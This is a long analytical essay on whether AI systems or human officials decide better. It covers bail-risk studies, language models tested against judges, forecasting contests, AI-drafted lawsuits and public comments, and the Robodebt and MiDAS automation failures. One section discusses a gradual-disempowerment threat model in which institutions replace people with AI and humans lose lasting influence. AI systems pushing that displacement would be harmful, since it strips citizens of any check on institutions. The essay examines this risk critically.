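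Selective labels can make a machine look better than it is. Suppose 100 defendants have identical criminal records. The judge releases 60 who have relatives in the courtroom, and six of them miss their trial dates. A machine given only these records will estimate a risk of 10 per cent for all 100 and recommend releasing the other 40. But perhaps the judge jailed those 40 because nobody had come to support them, and 16 of them would have missed trial if released. An analyst who assumes that the jailed defendants resemble the released ones will conclude that the machine's advice is better than the judge's decisions.

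### Goals and biases that the data hide

A machine can also predict its target well without accounting for other things that matter. A judge who cares about violence may jail a defendant who would certainly have come to court. An analyst who scores the judge only on missed court dates would count that decision as a mistake. Detention also does harm even when the prediction behind it was correct, since a defendant may lose a job or a home while in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes one way to include this, which is to assign a value to the harm from both outcomes, such as a new crime, and the decision to detain.

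The recorded outcomes may reflect the bias of earlier decisions. Suppose 20 per cent of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, but the police catch half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. A machine that predicts arrests perfectly will put the risk at 10 per cent for the first group and 5 per cent for the second, although both are equally likely to reoffend. More arrest records won't correct this error.

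The agency can't treat the officials' past decisions as the right answers either, because the officials would then have no errors by definition and the AI system could at best tie with them. The agency could instead pay independent doctors to examine a random sample of claimants, including some whom the officials refused. The doctors would make mistakes too, but they would not be judging their own decisions.

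### The New York bail study

The best-known attempt to overcome these problems is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. They used records of about 750,000 defendants whom New York City police arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict from each defendant's age, charge and criminal history whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. Under New York law at the time, judges were supposed to consider only this risk. Judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear.

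Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with selective labels by using differences in how strict judges are. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release they know, and let the algorithm choose the ten riskiest to jail. They then compare how the remaining 80 behaved with how the strict judge's 80 behaved, which they also know. The algorithm did better in this test.

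The study's main figures come from a broader simulation. If the algorithm had chosen whom to jail, failures to appear could have fallen by up to 24.7 per cent with no more people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more failures to appear, which matches the bail projection that Coglianese and Lai cite. The researchers also checked goals that their main target left out, and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

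These figures rest on weaker evidence than the comparison of strict and lenient judges. That comparison only tests what happens when the algorithm jails more people from a group that a judge had released. The simulation also releases people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved. The invented example of relatives in the courtroom shows how such an estimate can fail. The algorithm also never decided real cases in the New York courts, so the study couldn't show how police, lawyers or defendants would have responded to it.

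There are also some defendants whom even lenient judges almost never release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections fail here because they assume that every kind of case has some real chance of producing an observed outcome. It proposes training the machine on the experts' decisions where the experts are very confident, and on outcomes elsewhere. This may be a sensible way to build a system, but it can't show whether the system decides better than the experts in the cases where it copies them. The machine will also copy any prejudice that all the experts share.

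### What later bail research changed

Later work has narrowed the case for the algorithm. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) tries five ways of filling in the missing outcomes for models that predict failure to appear, and notes that all such methods depend on assumptions nobody can verify.

Random assignment avoids some of those assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge could either release an arrestee on a promise to return or demand cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that scores arrestees using their age and nine facts about their criminal history. A second formula converted the scores into the recommendation, based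 partly on how much risk the county would tolerate.

The random split helps because arrestees in the two groups are equally likely to behave well if released. Suppose the judge releases three fewer well-behaved people per hundred after seeing the score. The judge must then have made three more unnecessary demands for bail. The researchers can therefore measure how the score changes the number of unnecessary demands, even though they can't measure the total. Seeing the score made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy.

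The researchers also estimated how the PSA would have done alone. Among cases in which the judge didn't see the score, the judge demanded cash bail in about 25 per cent, while following the PSA would have meant demanding it in about 36 per cent. The outcome is known whenever the judge released the person, even if the PSA recommended bail. It is unknown if the PSA recommended release but the judge demanded bail, which happened in only about 8 per cent of cases. For those cases, the researchers calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had. Even with that uncertainty, following the PSA would clearly have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did.

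Whether this makes the judge better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as it did for the welfare agency. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues had clear evidence in the judge's favor only if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime the figure was 0.35, so someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail (a ratio of 0.1) can't tell from this experiment whether to prefer the judge or the PSA. But the experiment gave no clear support to the PSA alone at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

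The result doesn't refute the New York study. The PSA is a simple formula, while Kleinberg and colleagues used machine learning on a large set of local records. Some of the PSA's harshness may also come from the county's cut-off, which the county could change. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data from about 40 per cent of the experiment's cases, in one county. They also tested Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, and found that it too was harsher than the judge. But Llama 3 was given only the items that go into the PSA, while the judge conducted a hearing.

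Judges also differ from one another. Conversable Economist quotes Sunstein as reporting research in which algorithms outperformed 90 per cent of judges on bail, but the top 10 per cent of judges outperformed the algorithms. He thinks the best judges use information that the algorithms lack. The figures match a 2023 study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, which examined how judges did when they overrode an algorithm's recommendation. If that is his source, the judges already had the algorithm's advice. Either way, a court that compares an algorithm only with its average judge could replace its best judges with something worse.

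### Language models against federal judges

In bail cases, researchers can observe some outcomes. Appeals are harder to score because judges disagree about what a good decision is. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on appeals by giving it an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges.

The case was an appeal based on a real war crimes trial at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The materials varied in whether the defendant looked sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Legally, only precedent should matter. The judges responded to sympathy and showed little sign of responding to precedent, while GPT-4o and a group of law students did the opposite. Posner and Saran reworded the instructions to make the model act more like the judges, with little success. The 31 judges were divided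 among four versions of the case, or about eight per version, so the experiment can't measure precisely how much sympathy mattered to them.

The second experiment, in Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism*, used a more routine question. A court must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies to a car accident involving both states. The court sits either in Wyoming, which uses the law of the place where the accident happened, or in South Dakota, which has a looser test of which state has the more significant connection to the case. In an earlier study, 61 federal judges given the problem were legally correct 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors.

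The judges chose between two possible answers and did about as well as a coin flip would have, but they weren't necessarily guessing. A judge who always preferred one state's law, perhaps because it seemed fairer to accident victims, would also have been right about half the time. Posner and Saran call any departure from the law an "error", but acknowledge that a judge who applies a loose standard may be using the discretion it allows. Federal judges also usually have law clerks to research such questions, but the experiment compared the model with a judge working alone, so a real court might have done better.

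### Whether following the rule is a virtue

Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more closely made GPT-4o a better or worse judge, and conclude that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges are for. The definition of expected loss makes their point more exact, because an analyst who counts every departure from the law as a mistake has already assumed that following the law is the goal.

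For some purposes this is a good assumption. Drivers and insurers need to know which state's law will apply, and a predictable answer lets them settle without going to court. A judge who departs from the rule out of sympathy for one party harms the other and makes the next case harder to predict. In the welfare agency, two people with the same illness and work history should get the same answer, whoever reads their forms.

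A rule can also produce results that its makers didn't want. Suppose claimants have 30 days to appeal, and a woman files on day 31 because she was in intensive care. If the purpose of the deadline is to stop people reviving old cases, refusing her harms her without serving that purpose. A human official might find a way to accept the appeal. An AI system that always applies the deadline will make this mistake in every such case. The agency could write an exception for hospital patients, but it can't foresee every situation that needs one.

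Posner's doubts are about this kind of judgement. In a 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that law students, like AI models, apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. He argued that AI models learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to the motives and pressures behind real decisions. He would also want a human to decide close cases, though this is more about legitimacy than accuracy.

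The comparison with students suggests that the judges' decisions were better, but doesn't show it. We normally don't let students serve as judges because they lack experience, and the experiment didn't test whether experience improves decisions. Discretion reduces loss only if judges use it for good reasons. Mercy towards the woman in intensive care serves the purpose of the deadline. Leniency towards a war criminal because the file presents him attractively serves no obvious purpose, and a judge who is swayed by her situation may well be swayed by his portrayal too. To defend the judges, someone would have to show that their departures from the rules usually lead to better results.

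Language models are not consistent in every respect either. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In one version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Each model was highly consistent with itself, but a court that chose one of them would also be choosing a view of what a contract is.

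A model's answers can also depend on how someone asks the question. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites research finding that models' judgements about the ordinary meaning of words are extremely sensitive to the exact wording of the prompt. In the paper's own test, a model accepted a false description of an earlier ruling and reasoned from it. So even if sympathy for a defendant doesn't affect a model's answer, a lawyer's clever framing of the question may.

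### How quickly a comparison goes out of date

Forecasting contests avoid most of the problems that affect bail and appeals. The organisers ask about events that haven't happened yet, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. They later learn the answer to every question they score, whatever anyone predicted, and the forecasters' only goal is accuracy. This makes it easier to track how people and machines compare over time.

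Metaculus, a forecasting website, has repeatedly matched a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals. Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
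|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In mid-2025, the bots appeared to be far behind the professionals and losing ground. A year later, the difference between the teams was too small to distinguish from chance. This doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, and four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. An organisation that picked its bot carelessly could still do much worse than the professionals, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

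Other evidence supports this. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from a benchmark that compares AI models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that this was probably true then but that AI forecasters are now close to human performance. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the Metaculus scores support it.

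A forecasting record doesn't show that the same models can judge a disability claim, where the goal is more complicated and the right answer often stays unknown. But it does suggest caution about using old studies to rule out AI systems. The studies that found Llama 3 did poorly on bail and GPT-4o was unaffected by sympathy tested models that developers have since replaced. Studies of human judges probably go out of date more slowly, because courts replace judges more gradually.

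The welfare agency could prepare for this by keeping a random sample of claims that independent doctors have assessed, and hiding it from AI vendors so they can't train on it. When a new version arrives, the agency can test it on the sample and recalculate the loss in a few days. The agency should add recent claims regularly, since illnesses, jobs and benefit rules change too.

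## Who can influence and contest a decision

Somebody has to decide how bad a wrong denial is, where to set the AI system's cut-off and which claims to test it on. These choices affect every claimant, but few claimants will have any say in them. People can influence an AI system when someone sets its goal and chooses its data, when it collects the facts of a case, and when someone disputes the result. They can influence human officials at the same three points. At each point, people will again act only if their stakes and their chance of changing the result justify the effort and expense.

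### Setting the goal and choosing the data

Suppose 100,000 people a year claim disability benefit, and the agency considers raising the system's cut-off so that it refuses more doubtful claims. The change would deny 2,000 more valid claims a year, and each of those claimants would lose $10,000. Nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so each future claimant faces an expected loss of $200. She would have to spend far more than $200 worth of her time to find out that the cut-off exists, work out what the change would do and press the agency to drop it, and she would probably fail anyway. The agency would save at least $20 million, and a vendor whose $3 million contract is up for renewal has a strong incentive to give the agency what it wants.

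Claimants also have little influence over the rules that human officials apply. According to Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, American agencies must publish a proposed rule, accept public comments and answer the significant objections. But a major rule can attract hundreds of thousands of comments, so agencies give priority to well-advised parties that might sue, and many of the people affected never hear of the rule. Agencies can also shorten the process in an emergency. They expedited 55 rules in response to COVID-19, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

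An AI system can make decisions harder to influence or contest, because an agency may change a setting without announcing it and a vendor may call the setting a trade secret. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) quotes Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman's warning that opaque algorithms allow "corporate capture of public power". However, a cut-off is a single number that a court or legislature could order the agency to publish, while no agency could publish the attitudes of 500 officials.

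People also influence an AI system through its data, whether they want to or not. Katyal gives the example of a tool in Pennsylvania that helped decide which families needed child welfare services. Black families were more likely to be reported for minor matters, such as a missed doctor's appointment, so the data were likely to over-represent them. A family can't correct this over-representation by filling in its own form more carefully.

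### When a majority uses the system against a minority

The agency and the vendor have the advantage as long as the cut-off stays obscure, but it could become a political issue. If raising it saves $20 million and there are five million taxpayers, each gains $4, which is too little for anyone to write a letter about. But many taxpayers vote anyway, and a candidate who promises to halve wrongful payments gives them an easy reason to choose her. The 2,000 people who would each lose $10,000 can't outvote them.

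A minister who wants human officials to be stricter has to change the behaviour of hundreds of people, some of whom will quietly keep approving claimants they think are ill. With an AI system, the minister can change one setting overnight. This makes it easier for a majority to get its way, whether it wants to be harsh or generous.

Katyal looks to American constitutional law for a remedy. In a footnote to *Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court suggested that judges should look harder at laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities", because prejudice can stop ordinary politics from protecting them. The legal scholar John Hart Ely later developed this into a theory that judges should step in when the political process shuts people out or ignores their interests. Katyal wants courts or independent bodies to review AI systems in the same spirit, partly because minorities are often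 missing from the data. But missing data and a hostile majority need different remedies. An agency with too few records from one group can collect more, but more records won't help if voters want the system to refuse that group.

### Supplying facts and disputing the result

A woman who claims a benefit stands to gain or lose all of it, so she has a strong reason to take part, but she has difficulty knowing which facts matter. A careful official notices that a doctor's letter is missing and asks for it, while a rushed one refuses the claim. An agency can use a language model to put follow-up questions to her at any hour, in many languages and for very little money, but only if it builds the system to do so. If the system scores only the boxes on a form, she can't add anything else. Paid advisers may also learn which phrases make the system more likely to approve a claim. A phrase that sways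 one official may fail with the next, but it is likely to keep working on a shared system until somebody notices.

People have successfully challenged automated decisions that had serious consequences for them. Katyal describes a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities, whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. A federal court agreed that this denied her due process because the vendor had not explained which factors the algorithm used or why it reached this result. In Houston, teachers challenged secret software that scored their performance and had led to twelve dismissals. Experts who had access to the code concluded that the teachers could not meaningfully verify their scores. The court sided with the teachers in 2017, and the case settled a few months later.

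The West Virginia woman stood to lose $58,000. The teachers could lose their jobs, and they had a union to sue for them. If an algorithm had cost 10,000 people $300 each, probably nobody would have sued.

A successful challenge can do more good against a machine than against an official. Caputo observes that correcting one biased official's decision on appeal does little for the rest of the system, whereas an order to fix an algorithm improves every later case. But a claimant who sues recovers only her own benefit, so the gain to others gives her no extra reason to sue. The agency has more reason to resist, or to settle quietly with her and leave the algorithm unchanged. A union or charity that represents many claimants is more likely to insist on a general correction.

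### More lawsuits from people without lawyers

Generative AI is also making it easier to take part in human institutions. The best evidence comes from American federal courts, where *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined civil cases not brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11 per cent of these cases involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8 per cent, and the number of cases involving someone without a lawyer had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. It was largest in areas such as civil rights, where a plaintiff mainly has to tell a clear story, and close to zero in specialised areas such as patents.

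Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through an AI detector. The share containing AI-written text rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026. Since everyone gained access to the tools at about the same time, the study has no comparison group, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in lawsuits. But the timing, the kinds of case and the text all suggest that it did. Lawyers filed about as many cases as before, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would not have sued without AI.

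Some of these plaintiffs have gained. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a software manager named Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, calls AI "a game changer". Among cases that involved someone without a lawyer and ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that settlements rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter and dismissals by judges from about 1,200 to over 2,500, while outright wins stayed below 1 per cent. The mix of outcomes changed surprisingly little, given that easier filing might be expected to attract weaker cases.

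Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used features of writing style to identify complaints that AI had probably helped to draft. These cited more legal authorities than other recent complaints by people without lawyers, but they won no more often, and judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. People with weak cases may be more likely to rely on AI, so this doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's case. About 79 per cent of the likely AI users were suing for the first time in the sample, against 70 per cent of the others, so habitual litigants don't explain the pattern. The newcomers don't seem to be mainly poor either, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent.

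When people use AI to file their own lawsuits, courts and opponents can have more work to do. Shah and Levy found that by the second quarter of 2025, cases involving people without lawyers were generating 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry is a motion, response, order or hearing that somebody has to deal with. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports one law firm's finding that self-filed employment lawsuits rose by 49 per cent in a year. But the filings may also be easier to read. The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* cites a judge named Braswell, who often finds a litigant's arguments clearer when AI has helped to write them.

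### Public comments and appeals

Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that energy projects and green regulations have attracted large numbers of comments, often written with automated tools and AI. Some agencies are considering systems to screen them. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give each agency a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

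Not every agency is receiving large numbers of AI-written comments. Technology Policy Institute staff ran the comments from two Federal Communications Commission proceedings through an AI detector and found very few that AI had written. They had Claude write up the results in *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*. One of the proceedings had only 61 comments, so it is weak evidence about rules that people organise campaigns against.

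Agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in public comments rather than count the comments. Stuart Shapiro, a former White House budget official, says comment periods are "not a plebiscite" (Stat News, *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative*, 2026). Ten thousand copies of one argument should therefore count for little more than one copy, but they can make it hard to find a useful comment by somebody who knows the subject. AI can help find such comments. Agency staff interviewed by Erickson (2026) hoped AI would save time, reduce errors and help them take better account of the public's views, though they also had ethical and technical concerns.

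The law requires agencies to consider comments. If AI reads them, however, a written reply no longer shows that an official has thought about them, according to a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. The post also acknowledges that human officials may be too attached to their proposals to listen. According to *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026), leaders of the US transport department want AI to draft rules and reportedly see staff mainly as proofreaders. AI could then write a rule, the objections to it and the replies without any official reconsidering the rule.

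There is less evidence about appeals against refused benefits. Shah and Levy's conclusion lists immigration and benefit appeals among the areas with the largest increases in self-filed cases. But Cohen-Sasson found that the self-filed share fell by 2.3 percentage points in federal Social Security cases and by 3.7 points in immigration cases. Shah and Levy also class Social Security reviews as complex cases, and the self-filed share barely moved in that group. Someone bringing such a case must find a legal error in an existing record, which is harder than telling her own story. Appeals within an agency are usually simpler, so AI may affect them more.

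### When cheaper participation helps

Suppose a benefits tribunal can read 2,000 appeals a year carefully. Appealing takes a lot of effort, so only 1,500 people do it, and 900 of them are right. The tribunal reads every appeal and corrects all 900 mistakes. Then AI makes appealing take little effort, and 6,000 people appeal, of whom 2,400 are right. If the tribunal picks 2,000 appeals at random and rejects the rest, each appeal has a one in three chance of being read carefully, and the tribunal corrects only about 800 mistakes.

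The tribunal could correct more mistakes by reading more appeals or by selecting them better. With enough staff to read 4,000, it would correct about 1,600 mistakes. If it still read 2,000 but a sorting tool raised the share of valid appeals among them to 60 per cent, it would correct 1,200. Federal courts can't adjust as easily because, as Shah and Levy point out, only Congress can add judges, and current guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI. An agency can more easily use AI to handle the submissions that people produce with AI.

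The effort of appealing used to discourage hopeless cases, since few people would spend a week on an appeal they expected to lose. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that institutions used to treat competent-looking work as a sign of real competence, and that AI has broken this link. But effort was a poor filter for disability claims, because it kept out people who were too ill to write a good letter. A tribunal could instead look for evidence that a language model can't supply, such as test results sent directly by a hospital. Charging a fee would also reduce the number of appeals, but it would mainly deter the people who most need the money.

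### Caputo's proposal for a scrutable state

Caputo wants to use AI to make agencies easier to understand. Government needs expert agencies to deal with complicated problems, but judges, legislators and the public can't easily follow what the experts do. The law has responded by requiring more records and procedures, which have made agencies slower and even harder to follow. Caputo calls government action *scrutable* if outsiders can understand the reasons for it and tell who is responsible. AI could make an agency more scrutable without simplifying its work.

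When an agency proposed a rule, it would publish a plain explanation and provide a chatbot that cites the underlying documents. Another tool would help a person explain how the rule affects her and what evidence she has. AI would then group the comments by argument, and officials would treat form letters as a sign of public feeling rather than as separate evidence. Someone refused disability benefits would get a letter saying exactly what was missing, such as proof that she can't do desk work, and help with an appeal.

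Caputo also proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each important AI system, recording its purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses, updates, who is responsible for it, and what the vendor refuses to disclose. They would have to give notice when an update substantially changed the system's results, the factors it relies on, or its treatment of particular groups. If a system had passed a proper audit, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable unless a challenger pointed to a specific flaw.

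The notice requirement would stop the agency from quietly raising its cut-off and refusing 2,000 more valid claims. A dossier would also have given the West Virginia woman some of the information she had to sue for. Few claimants will read a dossier, but a charity's lawyer might, and one successful challenge could help thousands of people.

The audits are a weaker point because vendors will send experts to the meetings that decide what an AI system must do to pass, and claimants won't attend. If vendors get lenient standards, courts will then defer to the result. Caputo would divide the work among auditors inside the agency, outside bodies such as the GAO and a central office for the most important systems. This makes it harder for a vendor to influence them all, but doesn't give claimants a say in the standards.

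The explanations have a similar problem, because the agency that writes them saves money whenever a claimant gives up, and so could gain from misleading claimants. Caputo recognises this risk and notes that human officials can also write misleading reasons. The agency could test its letters by checking whether claimants win after supplying the evidence the letters said was missing.

Caputo accepts that rich organisations will have better AI tools. But they already know how to influence agencies, so ordinary people might still gain the most. The federal court data give this some support, since likely AI users were more often first-time plaintiffs. However, the fall in fee waivers suggests that the poorest people may benefit least.

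### Whether institutions would still need people

People can influence institutions through comments, lawsuits and votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions also serve people because they can't run without them. A government, even a dictatorship, needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army and police. If it treats them badly enough, it may lose revenue, or soldiers may refuse its orders.

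Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make institutions less dependent on people. Firms and governments will replace people with AI where it works better or costs less, and those that hold back will lose to competitors. Institutions will then have less reason to look after people. People may still vote, but their votes will have less effect. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent and might even lead to human extinction. Their closest existing example is the *rentier state*, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tends to be less responsive to its citizens.

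The evidence from the courts covers what it costs to take part, whereas this argument concerns how likely taking part is to make a difference. A claimant may one day be able to write a perfect appeal for free and send it to an agency that has no need to listen. At present, an official who thinks a new benefits rule is cruel can refuse to apply it, tell a journalist or go on strike. An agency that replaces its officials with machines loses that safeguard, though officials can use the same freedom to favour their friends or obstruct an elected government.

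Governments could tax the profits from AI and share them out. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of company with human owners for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment with redistribution and political safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Redistribution would prevent poverty only as long as the government remained willing to pay.

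Another reply is that people will fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only processes that make the problem worse and leave out political movements and conflict. This is a good reason to doubt that societies will gradually become powerless without a struggle, but a weaker reason to think that people will win, because strikes and mutinies work only while somebody needs the strikers and soldiers. People who want legal protections therefore have a better chance of getting them now than after AI has taken over most work.

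Dependence on labour may also matter less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments look after them, partly because they vote, though pensioners also live among workers who expect to retire themselves. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, but it was already a democracy before it found oil, and most of its adults still work and pay taxes. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive depending somewhat less on people, but not that they could survive hardly depending on them at all.

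Employment may be a poor measure of how much influence people have. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If the people on those teams mostly accept the AI's suggestions, they could keep their jobs but lose control of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with other AI systems. They also suggest limiting what AI may decide, but expect firms and governments to evade limits that cost them a lot.

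An agency that compares only its own officials with an AI system will miss the danger that the public loses influence. It may correctly find that switching saves $1 million a year and that its own contribution to that loss is too small to measure. If thousands of agencies and firms make the same choice, together they could cause a loss that none of them wanted. A legislature is better placed to prevent this, for example by requiring the police and the army to keep enough people that a government could not use force if those people refused to take part.

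## Capacity, delay and the scale of mistakes

A claimant can't contest a decision until the agency makes it, which may take months or years. The welfare agency should therefore also compare its officials and the AI system on *scale*, meaning how many cases each can decide, at what cost and speed, and how many people a single flaw in each can affect. Automation usually increases both numbers. It may clear the agency's queue, but it may also let a bad rule harm thousands of people before anyone stops it.

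### Delay as a kind of mistake

A woman who is too ill to work and waits eight months for her benefit has no more to live on in those months than someone wrongly refused. The agency may pay her the arrears, but by then she may have lost her home. A test of accuracy leaves out her wait and all undecided claims, so it makes a slow process look better than it is.

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that Brazil's courts had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, in a country of just over 210 million people. Each judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour per case, including the time needed to rule on evidence and procedure. Not every active case is late, but such a workload probably affects accuracy as well as speed. Researchers who give judges plenty of time with each test case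 will overestimate how well an overworked court decides.

### How a faster machine can overload appeals

Suppose the agency receives 1,200 claims a month. Its officials can decide 1,000 of them and get 5 per cent wrong. The AI system can decide all 1,200 but gets 8 per cent wrong. The appeals tribunal can correct 50 mistakes a month.

| Each month | Officials | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 1,000 | 1,200 |
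| Claims added to the queue | 200 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 96 |
| Mistakes corrected on appeal | 50 | 50 |
| Mistakes left for the tribunal | 0 | 46 |

After a year with the officials, 2,400 claims are waiting, and a new claimant waits about two and a half months for a decision. With the AI system, nobody waits for a first decision, but 552 people are waiting for the tribunal to hear their appeals, and the last of them will wait eleven months.

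The officials' queue is always about 4.3 times as long as the tribunal's (200 divided by 46), which favours the AI system if a month of waiting is equally bad in both. But waiting mainly harms people with valid claims. If only half of the claims in the officials' queue are valid, the ratio falls to about 2.2. The officials are then the better choice if a month with a wrong refusal is more than 2.2 times as bad as a month without an answer. The example also assumes that everyone with a wrong decision appeals and nobody else does. In practice, some people who were rightly refused will appeal and take up the tribunal's time, and some who were wrongly refused will give up.

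The agency could remove the new bottleneck by moving some officials to appeals, since the AI system now makes the first decisions. But if it bought the system to save on salaries, it will have dismissed the people who could have corrected the system's mistakes.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year. It compared this average with the income she had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the government asked her to show that she had reported correctly. If she did not, it demanded money.

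Averaging goes wrong whenever income is uneven. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The system spreads her $26,000 over the whole year, at $1,000 a fortnight, and so counts $13,000 as unreported income during the months she was on benefits. If each dollar of income reduces her benefit by 50 cents, the system calculates a debt of $6,500, although she owes nothing. An expert for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

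According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,000 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that officials had legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. In 2017 a senior official intentionally misled an investigation by the Ombudsman, who concluded that the scheme was lawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only after its Solicitor-General advised against it in September 2019. Assuming that debts were raised at a steady rate, stopping at the end of 2016,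 when the scheme was already under heavy public criticism, would have spared about two-thirds of the people affected.

Tribunals had meanwhile rejected averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the government kept using averaging against everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell senior officials about significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal publish them.

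Once the government gave in, it repaid the money fairly quickly. It decided in 2020 to cancel every debt that relied on averaging, and it had refunded $707.9 million by the time it settled a class action. Further compensation took much longer. In June 2026 a judge approved $475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for payment, more than eleven years after the scheme began.

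### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. It searched for cases where a claimant's information didn't match her employer's. A lawyer told Michigan Public (2015) that the system then issued a finding of fraud "without any human intervention". The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

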